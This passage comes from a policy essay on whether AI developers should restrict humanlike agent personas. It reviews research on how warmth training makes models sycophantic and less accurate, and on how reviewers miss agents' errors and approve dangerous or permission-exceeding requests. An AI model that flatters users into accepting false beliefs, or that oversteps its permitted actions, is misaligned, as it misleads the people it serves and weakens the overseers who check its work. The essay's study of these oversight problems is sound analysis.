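| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and tests. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worse cases.

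A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compares models' answers to the question of whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a model trained to be warm called coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy, and it could easily arise in a finance department. Suppose the manager writes to Heath Ledger, "This looks like the invoice we cleared last week, so it's fine, isn't it?" The manager wants a second opinion, but a sycophantic agent will repeat the manager's own in a friendly tone.

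Ibrahim and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process alone didn't explain the result. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length barely changed the result.

Warmth training left most of the models' scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics unchanged, so a developer or operator who relied on those tests would not notice the problem. This also suggests that the damage is limited to some tasks. Heath Ledger's routine work, such as extracting an amount and matching it to an order number, may suffer little. Its memos and replies to the manager are more at risk, because pleasing someone and being accurate can conflict there.

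All five models date from 2024, and developers may have since become better at combining warmth with accuracy. The researchers note that commercial training is more sophisticated than theirs. Their results show that a warm style can make a model less accurate, but not how large the effect would be in a current model.

### Training and system prompts

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a much less drastic change than training, giving the original versions of three models the warmth instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy sometimes fell, but by less than it did after training, and the results varied more between models and tests. The largest drops were 14 points for one model and 12 for another, both when users stated false beliefs.

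Firms that train a model to be warm should therefore worry more about the *Nature* paper than firms that only ask for a friendly tone. The two groups overlap because some developers let operators train models themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues made the warm version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is open to businesses. A developer that wanted to limit the practice would have more reason to review these training jobs than to review every system prompt that asks for a friendly tone.

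The researchers also distinguish a warm style from role-play, in which a model takes on an identity or a job. They didn't test role-play, so their results don't show whether telling a model that it is "Heath Ledger, accounts payable specialist" would make its work better, worse or no different. A firm could give its agent that name and title and still have it write in the cold style that caused no loss of accuracy.

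Warmth could do harm in two ways. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it led models to make more errors, and Yazan and colleagues found that it led people to accept more of the errors they saw. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in one experiment, but there is no obvious reason one would cancel the other.

### When an agent always sounds confident

Operators may also tell an agent to sound confident. A customer who asks about a delivery may not want to read three sentences of doubt, but that doubt is useful to a reviewer.

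*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to do better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

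The first-person wording, which helped more, was also the more humanlike of the two. A rule that banned agents from speaking in the first person, to make them seem less like colleagues, might therefore remove one of the few features known to reduce overreliance. Hedging didn't fully solve the problem, though. Yazan and colleagues note that in the same experiment, people with AI help did worse overall than people without it, even though they could search the web.

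People look for signs of doubt even when the AI gives none. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer. But they were guessing, and they rejected many right answers along with the wrong ones. A truthful signal from the chatbot would have given them a better basis for deciding.

Suppose Heath Ledger sends 100 packets, ten of which contain a serious error, and the manager has time to check 20 properly. If the agent expresses doubt about 20 packets, and those include seven of the ten errors, the manager can check those 20 and catch seven. If the system prompt tells the agent always to sound confident, the agent is just as accurate, but all 100 memos look alike. The manager then has to choose 20 at random and will catch two errors on average.

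Instructing an agent to sound humble isn't enough, because expressing doubt helps only when the agent does it where it is likely to be wrong. An agent that hedged in every memo would be no more useful than one that never hedged, and one that hedged at random would waste the manager's time.

An instruction to sound confident could also hide contradictions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people accepted 85% of Theta's consistent answers but only 62% of those that contradicted themselves. This 23-point gap is far larger than any difference between the videos. If a confident persona leads an agent to omit a detail that doesn't fit, such as a change in the vendor's bank details, it removes the kind of cue that people are best at using. This effect is untested in current models. An operator could avoid the risk by allowing a confident tone but requiring the agent to list anything it couldn't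 confirm.

### Which features affect checking?

The table separates what people think of an AI from what they do with its work. "Untested" means none of the experiments above measured it separately.

| Feature | Effect on beliefs or stated trust | Effect on reliance or checking |
|---|---|---|
| Human name alone | None found | Untested |
| Photograph | Seems slightly more human, with no clear change in trust | Untested |
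| Voice | Higher ratings for accuracy, and more trust when combined with a name | Untested for reviewers |
| "Teammate" instead of "tool" | Mixed | Untested for errors caught |
| "Companion" | People credit the AI with more of a mind | None found |
| Warm manner | Seems warmer and more human, with no general rise in trust | More agreement with wrong answers in one experiment |
| First-person doubt | Less confidence in the AI | Less agreement and more right answers |
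| Job title or place on the chart | Untested separately | Untested separately |

The evidence of harm is strongest for an agent's manner, especially warmth, and for wording that hides uncertainty. It is weakest for human names, although names attract most of the ridicule. A developer that banned names like Heath Ledger but didn't restrict how system prompts shape manner and wording would be regulating the feature with the least evidence of harm.

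Names could still do harm in an office. Nearly all of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the participants had no colleagues who also called the AI by name. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the managers who checked less carefully worked at firms that already had agents on their organization charts. A name may have an effect only in that kind of setting, or after months of use.

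Keeping the same name might also hide changes in an agent. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can behave differently from one month to the next because its developer has updated the model or someone has changed its instructions or given it new tools. When a human colleague leaves, the replacement has a new name, and people know to check the newcomer's work. If an invoicing agent called Heath Ledger were switched to a new model, it would keep its name and its good performance reviews. Nobody has tested whether managers would check the new model's first invoices more closely than they had checked the old model's last ones.

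## How much of weak supervision comes from framing?

Managers miss many of an AI agent's errors whatever their firm calls it. By a rough calculation from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the "AI employee" label accounts for only about a tenth of the errors missed by managers who saw that label, even at firms with agents on the organisation chart. Most of the missed errors seem to have other causes, such as how much people have to approve, deadlines, an agent's good record and the length of its logs.

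### Too many approvals

Most of the evidence on these causes comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look harder at some kinds of request than others.

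Anthropic also tested whether people would catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The agent had the same name throughout, so the name can't explain the decline. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and Anthropic published the figures to support a feature that replaces most of these requests with automated review.

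Many users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 105 of them to user review. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that didn't make the command's effects clear. OpenAI has seen similar habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe users who allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which lets an agent do almost anything. In their illustration, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would interrupt its user 720 times.

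People who stop approving each step may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving everything to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many errors users missed.

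### A good record and a deadline

People also decide how much checking a task deserves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or the AI had done well so far. Much of this is sensible, since a lunch order needs less checking than a contract, but it is hard to know when a closer look is needed.

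The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to help. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a hidden defect that passed the check. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

They did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. A manager reviewing invoices could make the same mistake by carefully confirming a total without checking whether the vendor's bank details had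 changed.

An agent's recent record also seemed to affect supervision. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only a hint that one success can undo the caution a failure creates.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, about a third of whom said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Almost as many watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably, and 42% sometimes skipped its reasoning or stopped reading partway through because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said of having three hours to deliver some work, "I'm not going to read anything." Earlier experimental findings on time pressure conflict, and the effect may depend on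 the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology.

People respond to errors they have seen, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If they expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, that chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a much larger drop than in their bids. The comparison is rough because success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not willingness to check its work.

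### Long logs

A complete record of an agent's actions can be too long to review properly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser and logs each step. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the order contained only two.

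The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took longest to review. The study used different tasks for each format, so the comparison is only exploratory. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

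In the third study, the researchers built the list into the full log and compared this new interface with the standard one. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old. With so few participants, all these estimates are uncertain, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance.

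Heath Ledger's tidy packets could likewise make the manager faster and more confident but no more accurate, even if the firm called the agent "invoice processor".

### Could better supervision replace rules about words?

One response is that developers should require better supervision and leave names and job titles alone. People check an agent's work less well when they face too many approvals and unreadable logs, whatever the agent is called. A firm that renamed Heath Ledger but left the manager with the same queue would probably gain little. Kropp, of the Boston Consulting Group, gives firms similar advice. But this approach depends on having effective ways to improve supervision, and trials of the proposed remedies have had mixed results.

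Giving reviewers better information has some of the strongest support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows, in a request that looks fine on its own.

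With an ordinary approval screen, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 33% when the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log, and to 24% when it organised the same facts into a statement of what the action would do. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance. Participants took 33 seconds to review the third screen, compared with 16 for the ordinary one, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A manager who reviews 100 requests a day would spend about half an hour more on them.

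Another remedy is to make people think for themselves before they approve anything. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Asking people about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding to their mental workload. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants thought it was more helpful, and asking both kinds of question may have been counterproductive. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

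A firm could also plant false invoices in the queue and tell managers which ones they missed. The nearest test is the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, who showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Support for naming a responsible person is weaker still. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an engineer describes checking an AI's output "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it", and complains that this makes the job harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that overreliance on automation appears to vary with accountability. Neither tested what happens when a firm makes one named person responsible for an agent's errors, so the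 recommendation is sensible but its effect has not yet been measured.

Paying people for accuracy may not make them check an AI's work more carefully. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and found that bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants also let more errors through when they had to correct each one they flagged. A firm that makes its manager fill in a form for every rejected invoice may therefore get fewer rejections.

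Some remedies rely less on the reviewer, such as having users write rules in advance about what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approving each action and with automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative among the study's 113 participants. In Anthropic's test, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it still missed 11%. These systems check for actions such as deleting data or leaking secrets, and they might not flag a forged invoice that matches a purchase order.

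### Can the causes be ranked?

It is tempting to line up the results and see which cause does the most damage.

| What changed | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "AI employee" instead of "AI tool", at firms with agents on the chart | Planted errors caught | About 39% to 32% |
| 50 or more earlier requests, compared with early in a session | Dangerous commands refused | About 17% to 5% |
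| A correct task between a visible failure and a hidden defect | Hidden defects fixed | 50% to 9% |
| Five visible errors instead of one | Average bid to use the tool | 27 to 21 cents |
| Full information instead of an ordinary approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | 55% to 33% |

These effects aren't comparable because the studies used different people, tasks and errors, and the size of each effect depends on how strongly the researchers applied the cause. For example, earlier requests might have done less harm than the "AI employee" label if there were ten of them, but far more if there were 500. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did realistic work than when paid online workers judged unfamiliar cases, so finance managers might do better than Anthropic's testers.

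The causes may also interact. Suppose a manager with plenty of time catches eight errors out of ten whatever the agent's title, while a hurried manager catches six if the agent is called a "tool" and four if it is called an "employee". With an "employee", the hurried manager would catch four more errors if given more time, and two more if the title were dropped. Time pressure therefore explains 100% of the loss and the title explains 50%, so there is no single figure for framing's share. In this example, a firm that fixed the workload could keep the title without missing more errors. If the title did equal harm at any workload, the firm would have to address both.

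To measure how much framing contributes, researchers would need to vary several causes in one experiment, as Beck and colleagues did with bonuses, the effort of correcting errors and the AI's early accuracy. Managers would review the same invoices, with planted errors, while the researchers randomly varied the agent's title, the length of the queue, the deadline, the agent's recent record and the length of its log. The researchers would count both false alarms and errors caught, and match the workloads to those in real finance departments.

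The spread of scores in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggests that such a study would need about 650 managers to detect a label effect at the low end of the estimates. Detecting whether a long queue changes that effect by the same amount would take about 2,600 managers, preferably from firms that already list agents on their organization charts. A large operator could run a version on its own review queues by randomly varying titles and batch sizes and planting a few false invoices.

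## What would restrictions cost in adoption and business freedom?

A rule on personas would place some burden on operators as soon as it took effect, but it is still uncertain whether it would help reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss. The size of the burden depends on why businesses use personas. Many of the advantages come from having any name or role at all, and operators could keep those under most rules.

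### What a persona does for a business

A name lets customers recognise an agent and ask for it again. Staff also need names so they can tell from a log which of two invoice agents changed a vendor's bank details. A code such as "AP-07" would identify the agent as well as a human name would, though it is harder to remember. An operator can give an agent a consistent voice without naming it, by writing style instructions in the system prompt.

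A job title such as "accounts payable specialist" makes an agent easier to use because a clerk with a question about an invoice can guess what the agent does, but a functional name such as "invoice processor" is just as clear. Treating an agent as a new hire also helps a firm assign tasks and permissions, because companies already know how to give someone a login, a supervisor and a spending limit, and how to withdraw them later. BNY does much of this for digital employees that have no human names, and another firm could do it without calling its agents employees.

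Vendors also like to compare an agent's price with a salary. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a paper on a commercial sales agent called Javo, reports that Javo performed no worse than human sales associates, within a margin of 7%, and cost 1.8% as much per conversation. A vendor can advertise that cost comparison without calling Javo an employee, although "hire Javo" is a better slogan than "license Javo".

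Customers might buy more, or staff might use an agent more, if its human name or manner makes it seem like a person. These benefits might be harder to get another way. Researchers have tested the effect on customers much more thoroughly than on staff.

### Telling customers that the seller is software

In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

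This loss comes from AI disclosure, which Anthropic's policy and the EU's AI Act already require of many operators. A ban on human names would add to the loss only if a chatbot disclosed as AI sells more as "Anna" than as "Sales Assistant". Luo and colleagues didn't report testing this. They found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but European law doesn't allow that delay.

Later studies found much smaller losses. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes an experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a machine made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made them 5.6% more likely to respond and raised their stated willingness to accept an order by 10.1%. The humanlike speech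 also helped when the chatbot had disclosed what it was, so at least one business gained from it without deceiving anyone. In separate experiments with voice agents, Schanke, Burtch and Ray found no evidence that disclosure affected people's trust in an investment game.

By 2026, labeling a chatbot as AI may tell people very little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for a government policy. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Showing people the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, cut the effect to 6.3 points and made people think worse of the campaign behind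 it. A rule requiring sales agents to reveal their instructions might therefore cost sellers far more than a rule requiring them to disclose that they are AI.

Familiarity with AI probably explains part of the change since 2019. Luo and colleagues found a smaller loss among customers who had used AI before. But the later studies also differ from the original in ways that would shrink the effect. Truck drivers want work from the platform that is calling them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to chat for at least two rounds. Someone who gets an unexpected sales call can hang up. None of the later studies repeated the original test on ordinary customers, so a firm that makes cold calls with a convincing voice could still lose many sales by disclosing that the caller is an AI.

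### Do humanlike agents sell more?

The best evidence for giving a chatbot a human name comes from a clothing retailer that buys back used clothes through Facebook Messenger. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, randomly gave the retailer's chatbot up to three humanlike features: a package of a human name, informal language and typing signals; a delay before each reply; and a joke. About 3% of customers completed a sale when the chatbot had none of these features, and about 13% did when it had all three. Only 27 or so of the 323 customers completed a sale, so the researchers ran a second trial with 546 people, testing only the package that included the name. Completed sales rose by about five percentage points, or roughly a dozen extra deals.

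That is a useful gain for a retailer, but the trial can't show how much of it came from the name. One drawback was that customers who met the chatbot with all three features reacted more strongly to the size of the cash offer, perhaps because they felt they were haggling with someone. In a small follow-up with 52 online workers, people liked the chatbot better when the researchers replaced its human name with "Customer Service Chatbot", although that result was borderline.

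Much more evidence suggests that names in general help. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies that compared robots, chatbots and algorithms with human staff. Overall, customers responded slightly worse to chatbots than to human staff (a correlation of −0.12). Chatbots with a name did better by 0.19, which would more than make up the difference. But a more humanlike appearance worsened responses to chatbots by 0.045 for each point on a nine-point scale, though it improved responses to robots.

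Gelbrich and colleagues counted any distinctive designation as a name. "OrderBot" would qualify, so an operator might keep most of the benefit of a name even if a developer banned human ones. They also compared named and unnamed chatbots across different studies, and the named ones may have been better in other ways. Their most quoted conclusion, that customers buy from automated agents as readily as from people, is weaker for chatbots than it sounds, because it rests on seven results about how customers actually behaved towards the firm.

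Some of the same researchers later analysed 1,191 results in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) and found signs that customers can see an agent as warm and competent without seeing it as human. They suggest that service managers may not need "costly humanlike design cues".

Humanlike features can also backfire. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) examined a telecommunications company whose chatbot had a young woman's name, a cartoon face and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Among angry customers, those who used the chatbot's name more often were less satisfied. That is weak evidence on its own, since angry customers may use a name sarcastically. But the paper also reports four experiments that varied how humanlike the chatbot was. Angry customers who met the more humanlike version were less satisfied,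 thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Other customers didn't react this way.

The humanlike features had raised customers' expectations, which the chatbot then failed to meet. The effect disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem. The telecommunications data are from 2016 and 2017, when customers rated the chatbot an average of 2.2 stars out of five, so a more capable agent would probably disappoint fewer people today. A complaints department still has reason to avoid a cheerful persona such as "Anna", even if the developer's policy allows it.

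*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large trial of a warm persona on a general-purpose chatbot. The trial randomly gave 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based platform, either a warm, empathetic persona or a concise, neutral one for 18 days, with the same underlying model. Users of the warm version exchanged 24.2% more messages with it and created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports. Among people who arrived with a task to do, the persona made no clear difference in the first session, but those given the warm one came back for 12.2% more sessions afterwards. One of the researchers works for the company behind Agnes, and extra messages also raise the operator's computing costs, but the trial measured what users actually did over more than two weeks.

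Warmth has some of the best evidence of commercial benefit and the clearest link to people accepting wrong answers. Limiting it would probably hurt most operators' business more than banning human names would.

### Adoption at work

The "AI employee" label didn't make the managers studied by Wiles and colleagues keener to adopt AI tools, more willing to spend time learning to work with AI, or more excited about what it could do for their productivity. The usual argument for using the label inside a firm is that staff will accept the agent more readily, and Kropp told Rogelberg that managers had hoped for this. The label might do more for a less enthusiastic workforce.

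In the survey that preceded the experiment, managers were more inclined to adopt AI where leaders presented it as a teammate or employee, but they also worried more about their jobs and had less trust in how the firm would use it. Managers were also more inclined to adopt AI where leaders presented it as a tool, without a comparable increase in worry. These are only correlations, but they give firms little reason to fear that dropping the word "employee" would slow adoption.

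The word "employee" can also provoke people. In 2024, Lattice, which makes software for managing staff, planned to give AI workers employee records, but a backlash made it withdraw some of the "rights" it had announced for them. It had also laid off 15% of its own staff, according to Rogelberg. People objected to the status the company had given the software, which it could have sold without employee records. The case shows that operators already face consequences for getting this wrong, without any rule from a developer. It is only one case, though, and plenty of firms have adopted employee language since.

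### Who would pay for each rule

A developer could ban human names for agents, ban presenting agents as employees, or require operators to name a person responsible for each agent's work. These restrictions would burden quite different businesses.

| Operator | Ban on human names | Ban on "employee" language | Duty to name a responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with 134 unnamed "digital employees" | Almost nothing | New job titles, directory entries and training materials | Little, if each agent already has a supervisor |
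| Shop with a chatbot called Sam | A new name and some lost recognition | Nothing | The owner's name on a form |
| Vendor whose clients name their own agents | Checking every client's choice | Checking clients' marketing and perhaps their internal documents | Collecting a name from every client and keeping it current |
| Game studio or companion app | Much of the product | Little | Little, but with little purpose |

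Renaming an agent is a small job for most firms. The firm that runs Heath Ledger would edit a system prompt, a chart and perhaps an email address. A company that has advertised a named assistant for years would lose recognition it has paid for, and might have to replace recordings, help pages and trademarks. The developer could spare companies most of this cost by applying the ban only to new agents, but then established companies would keep an advantage that newcomers couldn't have.

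Restrictions would burden small businesses more in proportion to their size. Working out whether a policy covers a chatbot named "Sam" takes a shopkeeper about as long as it takes a bank, but the bank has lawyers to do it. The shopkeeper is also more likely to have bought the chatbot from a vendor and never read the developer's policy.

Restrictions would be hardest to follow for a vendor whose clients rebrand its agent. Suppose it sells a customer service agent to 2,000 shops, each of which gives the agent its own brand and name. The vendor holds the contract with the developer, so it would be responsible for names the shops chose. Checking each name for five minutes would take about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and shops could change the names the next day. A ban on describing agents as employees would be even harder to follow, because the vendor would also have to know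 how each client describes the agent to its staff.

It isn't always clear what counts as a human name, especially across languages. *Deniz* is a common Turkish first name and also means "sea", and *Nour* is both an Arabic name and the word for "light". A reviewer in California could easily reject a product name that sounds ordinary in Istanbul, or miss a human name they have never heard. A rule that treats "employee" and "coworker" differently would also be hard to translate into German, where the usual word for an employee is *Mitarbeiter*, literally "coworker".

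Social norms also differ between countries. Japanese office workers often add the polite *-san* to company names, so they might well call an agent "AP-07-san" without thinking of it as a person. There were also hints in Google's six-country experiment that people in different countries react differently to humanlike chatbots. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms have to match an agent's voice to the social setting, not just find the voice that people generally prefer. A developer that imposed one style everywhere would take that choice away from operators who know their customers better than it does.

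The ban on employee language would intrude furthest on business freedom, because it would let a software supplier decide how a firm words its own charts, job descriptions and emails to staff. Many managers would resent that even if compliance cost them nothing. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues gives a developer little justification for the ban, since the label had no measurable effect on managers in general.

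Requiring firms to name a person responsible for an agent would let them keep every commercial benefit of its persona. The cost depends on what that person has to do. Just recording a name would cost almost nothing, but it may also achieve almost nothing. If the person has to check every item, the firm has to pay for their time. At 30 seconds per check, roughly what Microsoft reports for payments at BNY, checking 1,000 items a day would take more than eight hours. That is a full-time job, which might cancel much of the saving from the agent. Checking only a sample would cost less. When an agent carries a client's brand, it is also unclear whom to name, because the client's staff see the agent's work but the vendor may be the only one who can change its instructions.

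### Where the persona is the product

A detective game needs suspects with names, jobs and secrets. If a developer banned human names for every agent, the studio would have to use labels such as "Suspect 4". This would make nobody safer, because no reviewer relies on what a game character says to approve a payment. Interactive fiction, language practice with a pretend shopkeeper, and rehearsals for difficult conversations also need named characters. A rule meant to protect reviewers could exempt all these uses without protecting reviewers any less.

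Companion apps also sell a persona, so a rule against warmth or human names would remove much of what their customers come for. The commercial stakes are higher there than in an accounts department. In the Agnes experiment, people who opened with social chat came back for 49.4% more sessions when they had the warm persona, about four times the increase among people who arrived with a task. In their first session, the warm persona led them to chat more but not to produce significantly more files.

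The same result will worry anyone concerned about emotional dependence. But emotional dependence is a separate problem from careless checking, and OpenAI and several legislatures already address it with rules written for AI companions. If a developer tried to cover both problems with one rule on personas, the rule would probably be too strict for games and too vague for offices.

### Would operators switch to another model?

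An operator that dislikes a restriction can move to a developer that doesn't impose it. A bank like BNY, which already uses models from several developers, might not need a new contract. It would still have to retest each agent, because the new model may need different instructions to match invoices reliably, and may make different mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a figure for what this costs.

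*Selling in the Wild* gives an indirect indication of what restrictions could cost businesses. The researchers changed only the model and kept the interface, tools, prompt and guardrails the same. The rate at which engaged shoppers bought something was 21.6% higher with Javo than with a leading general-purpose model. Javo's makers had trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations, so two general-purpose models would probably differ by less. Even so, a retailer that switched models to keep the name "Anna" could easily lose more in sales than the name was worth.

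The firm that runs Heath Ledger could rename the agent in an afternoon. Switching to a new model would mean rerunning months of old invoices through it and comparing the results, so the firm would almost certainly rename the agent. It might also just delete the name from the system prompt and keep using it around the office.

Operators can avoid developers' policies more completely by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers. The developer of such a model can attach a licence, but it can't see an operator's system prompts or suspend the operator's access. This is already practical for a young company. Li and colleagues report that Agnes, a platform that reached 150,000 daily users within four months of launch, runs on its own model of about 8 billion parameters, built from one of Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models. A model that size may be good enough for chat but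 too weak for a finance department, and the operator has to pay for the computers, security and staff to run it.

Businesses that earn the most from an agent's persona, such as companion apps, are the most likely to switch to another developer. Ordinary employers have much less reason to switch. A developer would probably lose few customers if it restricted only agents whose work a person has to approve, and exempted companions and fiction, though a rival might still use the restriction in its advertising. A broad ban could push companion apps towards models whose developers can enforce neither the ban nor the existing rules on emotional dependence.

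## Should this be the model developer's responsibility?

Even if a narrow restriction would be a small burden for most operators, the model developer may be the wrong party to impose it. The developer doesn't employ the reviewer, doesn't see the organisation chart and may sell its own AI "coworker". But it already requires some operators to have a person check the model's work, so it has an interest in how well that person checks.

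### When the safeguard is a person

Anthropic and OpenAI allow some high-stakes uses of their models only if a person reviews the result. Suppose a recruiter must review the shortlists that a firm's agent produces, and the firm introduces the agent as a trusted colleague. If the recruiter then reviews the shortlists less thoroughly, the firm has weakened a safeguard that was a condition of its access to the model, and the developer would have reason to object.

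A developer can require proper review without dictating what businesses call their agents, as Anthropic already does for recruitment. However, Anthropic can rarely find out how carefully a recruiter reads, while a job title in a system prompt or an advertisement is easy to see. Police enforce speed limits for much the same reason, since they can measure speed but not attention. Restricting job titles would work only if those titles reliably went with careless review. That link is weak, because Wiles and colleagues found that the "AI employee" label had no measurable effect on managers in general.

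The argument also applies only where the developer requires review, as in recruitment or credit. For most of the invoices that the agent Heath Ledger handles, Anthropic has no safeguard of its own that the agent's name could undermine.

### What a developer can see

A firm with one invoice agent may miss only a handful of errors a year, too few to reveal a pattern. Because a developer supplies many firms, it could in principle notice that people correct agents less often when firms present the agents as employees.

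Anthropic has good reason to know that its customers' reviewers can't read everything AI agents produce, because its own employees can't either. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

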